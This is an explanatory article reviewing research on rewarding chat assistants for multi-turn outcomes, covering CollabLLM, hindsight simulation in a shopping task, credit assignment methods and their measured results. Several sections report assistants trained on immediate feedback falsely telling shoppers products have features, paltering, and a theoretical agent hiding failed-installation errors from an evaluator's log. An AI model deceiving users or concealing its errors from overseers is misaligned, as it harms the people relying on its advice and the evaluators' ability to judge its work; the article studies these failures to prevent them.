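Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants, assigned at random: plain Llama, Llama prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They first noted rough ideas, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

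Documents written with CollabLLM had an average rating of 8.50. About 57% of its users rated the document very good (9 to 10), compared with 39% for plain Llama. The 17.6% increase in user satisfaction reported in the paper's abstract appears to be the difference between these two shares in percentage points (56.9 minus 39.3).

The average ratings differed much less. According to a Microsoft blog post by Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM scored higher than the better of the other two assistants by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction. With roughly 67 people per assistant, differences that small could well be due to chance.

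CollabLLM's users also finished 129 seconds sooner than plain Llama's, which was about 10% less time, and took 15.6% less time than the prompted model's users. The study may understate this benefit because everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, even if a question would have let them finish after four.

Participants gave ratings every three exchanges during the conversation. Between the sixth and ninth exchange, the ratings fell for plain Llama and rose for the prompted model and CollabLLM. One participant complained that plain Llama "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the prompted model kept repeating its questions. CollabLLM had a milder form of this repetition problem, with one user having to repeat information they had already given.

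This is better evidence than the simulations that people can benefit from an assistant trained this way, at least when writing, because real users supplied the conversations and ratings, and the assistants were assigned at random. But the study again compares a model with CollabLLM training to models without it. Another group using an assistant trained on the same conversations with immediate rewards would have shown how much of the benefit came from scoring replies by their later effects.

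### Later tests and changes to the reward

Researchers have since applied CollabLLM to other models, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues used the official code to train Gemma 3 4B by DPO on stored conversations. The BLEU score rose from 32.2 to 33.1, less than the variation between runs, and math accuracy stayed at 82.3%. They attribute the lack of clear improvement to the stored conversations, which don't show how the model's own replies would change what follows.

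This is a poor result for the stored-data version of CollabLLM, but it doesn't test the versions that simulate new conversations during training. The set-up must also have been much easier, because a 4-billion-parameter model scored 82% on mathematics before training, compared with 11% for the larger Llama. That left less room to improve.

Simulating conversations during training wasn't a complete solution either. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary prompted simulator and rewarded only the final result, mathematics accuracy rose to 89.3% but BLEU fell to 26.1. When they trained the simulator first, accuracy was 91.5% and BLEU was 34.6.

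*Reasoning While Asking* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared CollabLLM with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model with ordinary instruction tuning. CollabLLM scored lower on mathematics (16.2% against 21.3%) and coding (10.2% against 15.5%), but higher on documents (28.0 against 8.5). Differences between the underlying models could explain much of this pattern, since Wu and colleagues built CollabLLM on Llama.

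Several later methods change how the reward treats questions. Chen and colleagues reward questions only if the final answer is right, and give less for each additional question. As written, though, their formula still gives a correct answer with one helpful question up to twice the reward of an equally correct answer without one, so a model could earn more by asking about something it had already worked out.

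The interactivity rating also distinguishes poorly between useful and less useful questions. In *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), a study of film recommendations, two questions about the same request for a comedy received CollabLLM-style ratings of 0.9 and 0.8. The first was more than twice as informative (1.73 against 0.73) by a direct measure of how much each exchange narrowed down the options. But replacing the rating with this measure in supervised fine-tuning only slightly raised the share of simulated conversations that reached the right film, from 25.3% to 26.6% on one dataset and from 28.7% to 28.9% on the other.

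Developers can now run CollabLLM with verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. verl's *Recipe* (2025) uses GRPO and gives accuracy and interactivity equal weight by default. Engineers working with this version found that a coarse AI judge could lead the model to produce repetitive or meaningless text, according to Volcano Engine Developer Services' *How CollabLLM Redefines LLM Collaboration with Multi‑Turn Training*. They addressed this with separate scores for task success, interactivity and length, a strict format check and a more detailed rubric. The article gives no figures for how often the problem occurred.

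The reward can also leave out interactivity. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) rewards a whole conversation by its task score minus a very small penalty for the user's effort. The assistant is also trained to predict the user's response to a draft. If it predicts a complaint, it revises the draft before showing it. When only the user has the missing information, it can ask for it instead.

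This moves some of the looking ahead from training into the conversation itself. On mathematics, the method raised accuracy from 74.1% with ordinary GRPO to 79.6%. It also reduced the number of messages users had to send by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, compared with the same reward without training on predictions. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged the model to ask more clarifying questions, its task score fell in all three domains, which is evidence against treating more questions as a sign of better collaboration.

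Changing the other criteria can matter too. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) trained models on the same scientific conversations with either CollabLLM's general reward or one that also counted justification, logic and novelty. An AI judge from a different model family than the judge used in training preferred conversations from models trained with the second reward in 65.3% of length-matched comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, the general reward cut the average reply on a set of science conversations from 469 to 298 tokens. Gaddipati and colleagues argue that the shorter replies lost scientific rigour.

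On a test of solving problems within five exchanges, however, the science-aware reward did worse than the general one. The Llama model trained with it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 43% for the general reward and 47% before either kind of training. Although both rewards accounted for effects several turns ahead, training with either made this model worse at finishing a task over several turns.

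The amount of computation simulation requires remains an obstacle for larger models. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that judging intermediate steps by simulated continuations takes 8 to 10 times as many samples. They instead learn a score for each turn from the final outcomes of complete conversations.

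## Asking for feedback after the outcome is shown

CollabLLM's simulations stop when the conversation does, so they can miss the harm when a shopper buys the wrong television. In January 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed *hindsight simulation*, which means simulating what happens after the user acts on the advice and showing the evaluator the result before asking for feedback. They call the training method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. It works as follows:

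1. A user consults the assistant.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying a television or leaving the shop.
3. A *world model*, which predicts how events will unfold, simulates the outcome. It might report that the television has only 4K resolution.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome rates the exchange, or compares it with another one.
5. DPO or PPO trains the assistant on this feedback in the usual way.

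Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would let people act on bad advice. Rewarding a model for what real users do later can also train it to steer their behavior.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation ends at time *k* and the user then acts for *N* steps. Each step brings a reward r(s, a), which depends on the state of the world *s* and the user's action *a*. The *hindsight value* of what happened is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted:

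U = γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ) + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺ r(sₖ₊ₙ, aₖ₊ₙ), where n = N

When the chat ends, the user can only estimate this sum. Let *z* be the user's state of mind at that point, including everything the chat has led them to believe. Let EU(s, z) be the average of U if the world is in state *s* and a user with state of mind *z* acts in it. The *foresight value* is

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

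where *b* is the user's own belief about the world. The *expected hindsight value* is

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s)

where *P* is the world model's belief. In both formulas, *z* affects what the user does. In the foresight value it also affects how well the user expects things to turn out, so an assistant can raise that value just by making the user more optimistic.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The shopper buys it if they think it's more likely than not to have 8K. The true chance is 20%. The last column is for a poor world model, in which the chance is 40%.

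| What the chatbot tells the shopper | Shopper's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate model | Hindsight value, poor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know, but 8K is unlikely | 20% | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It probably has 8K | 70% | Buys | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| It definitely has 8K | 99% | Buys | 0.98 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

Immediate feedback rewards every increase in the shopper's confidence, even after they have decided to buy. When feedback is given after the outcome is shown, raising that confidence from 70% to 99% adds nothing to the score, and persuading the shopper to buy lowers it. The honest reply then ranks first even with the poor world model.

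This works because the conversation is not in the world model's prompt. If it were, the chatbot's confident claim might raise the world model's estimate from 40% to 90%, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do little harm as long as the chatbot's words can't influence them.

That is only partly true. A world model that put the chance of 8K at 60% would give buying a value of 0.2, so training would teach the chatbot to sell this television. Keeping the conversation out of the prompt removes the reward for inflating the shopper's beliefs, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. The evaluator still reads the conversation, so a more charming chatbot might get a better rating for the same outcome.

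### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's appendix contains a theorem about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. It assumes that:

- rewards lie between fixed limits, r_min and r_max;
- the discount factor γ is below 1;
- the evaluator sees *N* steps of the outcome and judges the rewards in them accurately;
- the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a factor β for how sensitive they are to differences in reward.

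If two outcomes o and o′ start from the same information and have total rewards R(o) and R(o′), the probability that the evaluator prefers o lies between

σ(β(R(o) − R(o′) − ε)) and σ(β(R(o) − R(o′) + ε)), where ε = γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here ε is an upper limit on how much difference the unseen rewards could make. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, ε is 18 with no hindsight, 2.2 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.09 with 50. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices therefore come as close as we like to those of someone who sees the whole future.

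The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation, because ε accounts only for rewards that arrive too late for the evaluator to see. The case for imperfect simulations rests on the independence argument and experiments.

### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, the chatbot's prompt lists three products, each with a price and eight features. The prompt may describe a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified. The shopper can't see the features, or sometimes even the prices, so they have to ask. They have one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios they also want to pay as little as possible.

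*True utility* measures how well the purchase serves the shopper. As before, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores 1 if price doesn't matter. Otherwise, its score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one test, the shopper wanted the cheapest television with 8K. The chatbot's prompt didn't specify B's resolution, and the table is based on the assumption that B doesn't have 8K.

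| Purchase | Price | Resolution in the chatbot's prompt | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that B had 8K and was the cheapest choice, so the shopper bought it. One trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

Liang and colleagues trained two small assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and collected 11,000 preference pairs for each, keeping 1,000 for validation. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy, and chose the shop with the better service. Under immediate feedback, it made this choice without learning how the purchases turned out.

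The baseline that Liang and colleagues call RLHF therefore used feedback from an AI rather than people. They compared the AI's judgments with people's on ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The AI agreed with the majority's choice of shop in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only about 75%.

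The baseline already judged whole conversations, but without knowing what the shopper had really bought.

### Satisfaction rises while utility falls

The researchers tested two amounts of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the shopper gets limited information, such as whether the product they bought meets their requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, they get full information, including about the products they didn't buy. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

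| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, DPO | True utility, DPO | Satisfaction, PPO | True utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something unsuitable, since each such purchase scores −1 and nothing else scores below 0. A developer who tracked only satisfaction would have thought training was going very well and picked the worst model in the table.

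Partial hindsight gave more than 90% of the improvement that oracle hindsight did. This matters because customers usually learn only about the product they took home.

Liang and colleagues also had the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulate the outcomes, to test how much the quality of the simulation matters. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter world model simulated them and −0.71 with immediate feedback. The smaller model's simulations worked nearly as well as the larger model's, at least for outcomes as simple as whether a television has 8K.

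It is less clear how much the larger model had to predict. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues wrote that the system gives the shopper "ground truth information about the outcome". In a later version, they described the larger model as simulating the outcome, but reported the same scores. If the larger model could look up the product's features, its results are weak evidence of how well the method tolerates mistakes.

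The version published in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the computational linguistics conference ACL also tests restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Liang and colleagues report substantial improvements there too. Both tasks are structured like the shop, with eight attributes per option, each described in the prompt as good, bad or unspecified.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and one with partial hindsight, on 200 people. Each person shopped with one of the two chatbots in one of ten scenarios. They could ask about the required feature or the price, and saw replies the chatbot had written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

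| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally happy with both chatbots. Once they knew the outcome, their rating of the one trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their rating of the one trained with hindsight barely changed. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, and the other had made none.

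The study also suggests that a chatbot can be honest without losing much goodwill. In the simulations, satisfaction was far lower for models trained with hindsight, but real people's first ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05 points. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, these ratings also predicted true utility, but for the other chatbot the two were not significantly related.

This is good evidence that simulated feedback can produce a chatbot that serves real people better. However, the sample of chatbot behaviour is small, because the 200 people all saw prepared responses from the same ten scenarios. They also made choices to meet an assigned requirement rather than their own.

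People who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who turned down a suitable product never learned that it was suitable. If the feedback used in training has the same gap, a chatbot could wrongly discourage customers from buying and receive little penalty for it.

Liang and colleagues show a related failure with a shopper who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot's prompt listed two, at $950 and $770. The model trained with partial hindsight told the shopper that the $950 one was the only match, and the shopper bought it. The purchase had a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81, but nothing in the outcome revealed the cheaper dishwasher. Oracle hindsight could have exposed the omission.

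### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained models on tasks unrelated to shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise made-up content. TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness, including whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's stated preferences and whether it protects private email addresses.

| Test | Llama-3-8B before this training | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
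|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises made-up answers (HaluEval) | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Average accuracy on hallucination tests (TrustLLM) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Changes answers to suit the user (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Refuses to reveal private email addresses | 62% | 58% | 71% |

Similar carry-over appears on TruthfulQA, where a model has to choose between a true answer and a false one. The scores come without margins of error, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but they are consistently in the same direction. A plausible explanation is that learning to admit when it doesn't know a television's resolution makes a chatbot somewhat more cautious in general, which would also fit the higher rate of refusals.

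### What the chatbot knows and what it claims

A chatbot could make false claims because training has confused it about the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by looking more closely at the same models trained on immediate feedback. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without caring whether it is true.

The researchers created three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, changing only what they told the chatbot in its prompt about the requested feature of the cheapest product. They chose the cheapest because a customer would be most pleased to hear that it was suitable. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature.

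| Feature in the chatbot's prompt | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7B ended up with similar rates of false claims, 79% when the feature was unspecified and 71% when it was absent.

The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probability of each option as a measure of what the model believed. Their *Bullshit Index* compares these beliefs with the model's claims:

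BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, *y* is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it denies it, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. An index near 0 means that the model's claims either closely follow its beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means that its claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs.

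Training on immediate feedback raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, but not much worse at recognizing it. If so, giving the chatbot better product information would not solve the problem.

Some of the damage came from *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a misleading impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. A judge that checked each sentence for accuracy could miss it. Paltering became more common and more harmful after training. With three other kinds of misleading language held constant, it was associated with a 0.49-point drop in the shopper's utility before training and a 0.89-point drop afterwards.

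In another example, a shopper needed a television with an OLED panel. The chatbot's prompt listed one of three televisions as LED and didn't give the panel type of the other two. Before training, the chatbot explained this and offered to look for other models. After training, it suggested that the other two could have deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which a shopper could easily take to mean OLED.

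More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating from the simulated evaluator. The problem also appeared less strongly outside the shop, where the four kinds of misleading language became about 8 to 10% more frequent across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. The study reuses models from the RLHS experiments, so it explains that failure in more detail but isn't an independent replication. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues suggest hindsight simulation as a remedy.

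### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The television's resolution is already fixed when the chatbot describes it, so the shopper lacks a fact about the present as well as having to predict the future. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of what happens when evaluators can't see everything that has already taken place.

In one example, an AI agent installs software while a person judges its work from a log. If an installation fails, an error message appears in the log, but the agent can add a command that hides it. Successful installations still show up, so the agent gets full credit for them, while a hidden failure looks as if the agent had never tried. Unless the evaluator is suspicious enough of logs with no record of the installation, the agent learns during training to hide its errors.

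To describe this in general, let G be the true value of what the agent did and G_obs its value in the eyes of an evaluator who sees only part of it. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), the amount by which the evaluator underestimates it

Ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G. Lang and colleagues prove that if these are different policies, the one RLHF favours must have at least one of two faults compared with the truly best policy. *Deceptive inflation* means that it looks better while the evaluator overestimates it more. *Overjustification* means that it does worse while the evaluator underestimates it less, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan what to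 do next.

The proof starts from the definition G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. The policy RLHF favours has a higher G_obs and a lower G than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a larger E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller E⁻, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that what happens completely determines what the evaluator sees, though different events can look the same.

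A developer could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given those beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback was equally consistent with an evaluator who didn't mind hidden errors, so even unlimited data could not have ruled that possibility out. Real evaluators' beliefs also vary and are hard to measure. RLHS avoids modelling them by giving the evaluator more information.

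Limited time can have a similar effect to a limited view. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies people who have only 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's work, and argues that training can make the model better at convincing them that its wrong answers are right.

Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from this one because they are concerned with what happens after the interaction. But in their shop, a judge who could read the chatbot's product information would spot the false claim about 8K without simulating a purchase. Training with such a judge would show how much of the improvement comes from seeing the outcome and how much from having the facts. If the facts alone were enough, checking claims against the product information would be a simpler solution.

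### Outcomes that are harder to simulate

Simulation should be more useful when no one has the relevant facts yet, as when a user asks whether to take a course or change jobs. It is also hardest in these cases, because a career move, unlike a single purchase, leads to years of further decisions and its success depends on other people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of cause and effect, and that people with different tastes and attitudes to risk may value the same outcome differently.

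Even a perfectly simulated outcome can mislead the evaluator. Suppose a user with a cold gets an antibiotic on an assistant's advice and feels better a week later. Most colds clear up anyway, but the user may well credit the antibiotic and rate the advice highly. The evaluator would also need to see what would have happened without the antibiotic, including any side effects avoided. This problem hardly arises in the shop example, because the evaluator can see directly whether the television has 8K.

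A world model may also reproduce the misconception the assistant is supposed to correct. If it predicts that antibiotics cure colds, hindsight feedback will reward the wrong advice, even if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

### False reassurance and missing questions

These experiments measure false reassurance, which is close to what happened with GPT-4o but different from failing to ask a clarifying question. The shop chatbot lacks a fact about a product, and the shopper can't supply it, so the chatbot should admit that it doesn't know. In the football example, the user has the missing information, and the assistant can get it by asking.

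In both cases, though, the assistant doesn't know something it needs, and the judge can't tell that a confident reply is a guess. The double-turn preferences of Zhang and colleagues correct the judge by showing it the next answer, and hindsight simulation does so by showing it the later purchase.

Training with hindsight could therefore encourage questions, but these experiments don't test that. In the published examples, shoppers state their requirement in their first message, so the chatbot has little to ask. A better test would start with someone who asks for "a good television" and doesn't mention that they plan to watch 3D films. If the chatbot asked how they would use it, that might lead to a better purchase and a higher rating. But the rating would cover the whole conversation, so it wouldn't show whether the question or the later recommendation deserved the credit.

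## Dividing a final reward among the turns

Suppose a shopper asks for "a good television" and the conversation goes like this:

1. The assistant asks what they plan to watch, and the shopper says 3D films.
2. The assistant recommends a set that can show them.
3. The assistant asks how old their present television is, and the shopper says six years.
4. The assistant gives the price, and the shopper buys the set and is happy with it.

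The conversation earns a reward of 1. The question in turn 1 made the recommendation possible, while the question in turn 3 changed nothing. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each turn contributed to the final reward.

The simplest method is to give every turn the same credit. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional dialogues, points out that standard GRPO does this in conversations. If 60% of conversations with the same opening succeed, every turn in a successful one gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, even a useless question. Every turn in a failed one gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, even a good question whose answer the assistant later ignored.

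Over many conversations, these errors cancel out. Suppose the useful question appears in half of the conversations and raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, while the useless one makes no difference. The useful question then averages 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.20, and the useless one averages 0.

So shared credit favors better replies on average, but it is noisy. If the useless question also lowered the reward by 0.02 because it wasted the shopper's time, a developer would need roughly 5,000 conversations with the question and 5,000 without it to be fairly sure the loss was real.

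A model also learns nothing from shared credit when all the conversations in a group succeed or all of them fail, because every score then equals the average. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service assistants and found that this happened in 39% of groups for an 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

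### Two futures from the same point

To find out what one reply contributed, a developer can go back to that point, try another reply and see how both conversations end. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, built a training method called REFUEL on this idea:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two replies, a and a′, to the same history h.
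3. Both conversations continue to the end, and a reward model scores each as a whole, giving R(τ) and R(τ′).
4. Training adjusts the policy until its preference between the two replies matches the difference in scores.

Both conversations share everything before the two replies, so R(τ) − R(τ′) equals, on average, the difference between the replies' action values. The adjustment in step 4 minimises the squared gap between the two sides of

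(1/η) × [ln(π_new(a|h) / π_old(a|h)) − ln(π_new(a′|h) / π_old(a′|h))] = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Here π_old and π_new are the policy before and after the update, and η controls the size of the change. If η is 1, a question leads to a score of 0.9, and a guess leads to a score of 0.4, the update multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

The multiturn-aware reward averages the scores of several continuations of each reply. REFUEL runs only one continuation per reply and relies on training over many histories to average out the noise. It also doesn't use the second network that PPO needs to predict scores.

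Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy whose conversations and replies the current policy already has some chance of producing. So REFUEL, like GRPO, can't reinforce clarifying questions if the model never asks them.

In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B learned from conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the untrained model, and the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's. REBEL is the single-reply method that REFUEL builds on.

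| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, training only the last reply | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL, counting later effects but starting from stored conversations | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 53.6% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

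REFUEL does worst of the four at turn 1 and best at turns 4 and 5, as a method that trades immediate appeal for later benefit should. But its average lead over either version of REBEL is only about 2 percentage points, and with 500 test conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

The second row of the table also suggests that counting later effects isn't enough if the earlier turns come from another model's conversations. None of these figures show whether REFUEL's model asked more or better questions.

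### Preferences between whole conversations

People can often say which of two conversations went better even when they can't score either one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only preferences between finished conversations.

Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) values a reply by the probability that the conversation it leads to will beat another conversation by the same policy. It subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A second network learns to predict these values, so a turn gets credit when it raises the predicted chance of winning.

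In MTPO, the rival conversation starts from the beginning, not from the current turn. Suppose a tutor has already bored a student for ten minutes. One of two possible replies may lead to a slightly better lesson and clearly win a direct comparison with the other. MTPO would still score the two replies similarly, because both lessons will probably lose to an ordinary one.

The policy's rival improves as the policy does. Shani and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to a policy that no other policy beats on average, after accounting for the penalty for drifting. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, MTPO doesn't assume that a single score explains every preference, so it allows for the possibility that people may prefer lesson A to B, B to C and C to A.

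Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on a teacher model that wasn't given its simulated students' learning habits, such as preferring discussion to lectures. Gemini Ultra judged which of two lessons was better. With 3-billion-parameter models, the stronger variant of MTPO beat a model trained on ratings of single turns in 95% of comparisons. It beat a model whose reward came from preferences between whole conversations, using the Bradley-Terry formula, in 86%. With 770-million-parameter models, these figures were 72% and 71%.

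Another baseline used labels for single turns, but compared the two candidate replies only after continuing the conversation from each one to the end. Its model did no better than one trained on a judge's guesses about later effects, winning 48.5% of comparisons between the two. One explanation from Shani and colleagues is that training changes the policy, so labels based on what the old policy would have done next go out of date.

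Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and also judged the main comparison, so the results show that MTPO learned Gemini Ultra's preferences better but don't show that students learned more.

### A judge that knows the ending

An AI judge can also read the finished conversation and decide which turns mattered. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, did this for role-played social situations, such as negotiations, in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o gave every utterance aₜ a rating A between 0 and 1 for its contribution, and the reward was

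rₜ = G × A(aₜ, τ)

where G is a score out of 10 for how well the character achieved its goal in the whole conversation τ. Yu and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that utterance. The outcome is a reply-level judge again, but one that learned from labels made with knowledge of the ending.

The table shows the average goal score on hard scenarios after training with each way of dividing the final score. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 6.76.

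| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| The full final score | 5.61 |
| The full score for one chosen utterance, nothing for the rest | 6.64 |
| A share of the score, with shares adding up to 100% | 6.74 |
| The score times an independent rating from 0 to 1 | 7.21 |

Dividing the credit among turns made the model clearly worse, and only rating each turn independently improved it. When shares must add up to 100%, an excellent turn's share depends on the quality of the other turns. In a five-turn conversation, it gets about 20% if the other four are also excellent, but nearly everything if they are poor.

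Yu and colleagues also tested whether the judge needed to see how the conversation ended. They made one set of labels from the conversation so far and another from the whole conversation, and kept the later training the same. The model scored 6.69 with the first set and 7.81 with the second. Both versions also rewarded building relationships and seeking information. This is some of the most direct evidence that a judge scores single replies better when it sees later turns.

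The size of the gain is less certain, because GPT-4o both labelled the utterances and graded the results. People scored the final model 5.89 and a model trained with an earlier method 5.41, a gain of 0.48. The gain between the same two models was 0.97 in GPT-4o's scores.

Multiplying by the final score also brings back some of the noise of shared credit. An utterance rated 0.9 in a conversation that scored 2 gets 1.8 points, the same as one rated 0.2 in a conversation that scored 9. A judge that is shown the ending may also give too much credit to the turns before it, as people do when they praise a gambler for a winning bet. Labels from different AI models correlated above 0.7, but the models could share this bias.

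### Learning the split from outcomes

Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), the method Wang, Chen and colleagues use to learn each turn's credit from final outcomes, starts with two copies of the assistant model. Training changes one copy, π_φ, and leaves the other, π_ref, fixed. The reward for a token y is a log-ratio:

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y | all earlier text) / π_ref(y | all earlier text)]

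where β sets the scale. Adding up the rewards of all the tokens in turn k gives the turn's score, sₖ. Adding up the turns gives a score for the whole conversation, and training adjusts π_φ until this total, passed through the logistic function, predicts the outcome R. The copy in training therefore learns to make the text of successful conversations more probable. A turn scores highly if that copy finds it much more probable than the fixed copy does.

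In practice the scale of these scores drifts during training. A normalised version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide the actual outcome among the turns, with a softmax:

wₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), and turn k receives wₖ × R

The temperature T controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose the four turns about the television score 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2. At T = 0.4, the value Wang and colleagues used, the turns get 61%, 22%, 3% and 14% of the reward. At T = 0.05 the first turn gets almost all of it. At T = 10 the split is nearly equal, with each turn getting between 23% and 26%.

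Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on three tasks with simulated users: solving mathematics problems that the user revealed bit by bit, writing documents, and diagnosing and advising patients. The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each conversation with the average of the others in its group, much as GRPO does. Each score is task performance out of 100, minus about 5 points per 1,000 tokens.

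| How each turn gets its reward | Tutoring, accuracy | Tutoring, score | Writing, score | Medical advice, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 29.06 | 21.82 | 35.34 | 61.22 |
| Weights from an AI judge | 28.87 | 22.59 | 37.20 | 62.03 |
| Random weights | 30.00 | 24.01 | 33.45 | 60.82 |
| ITPO | 29.06 | 26.08 | 39.12 | 63.49 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.50 | 29.33 | 39.59 | 66.14 |

Norm-ITPO scored highest on all three tasks. In tutoring, it scored 7.5 points higher than shared credit, but more than half of that gain came from shorter replies, and accuracy rose by only 3.4 points. With GRPO, its lead over shared credit was 5.4 points in tutoring and 7.0 in medical advice, but only 0.6 in writing.

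Random weights did better than the AI judge in tutoring, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two. With GRPO, though, the judge beat random weights by 1.9 points. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the best available, so the experiment is little evidence of what a strong judge could do.

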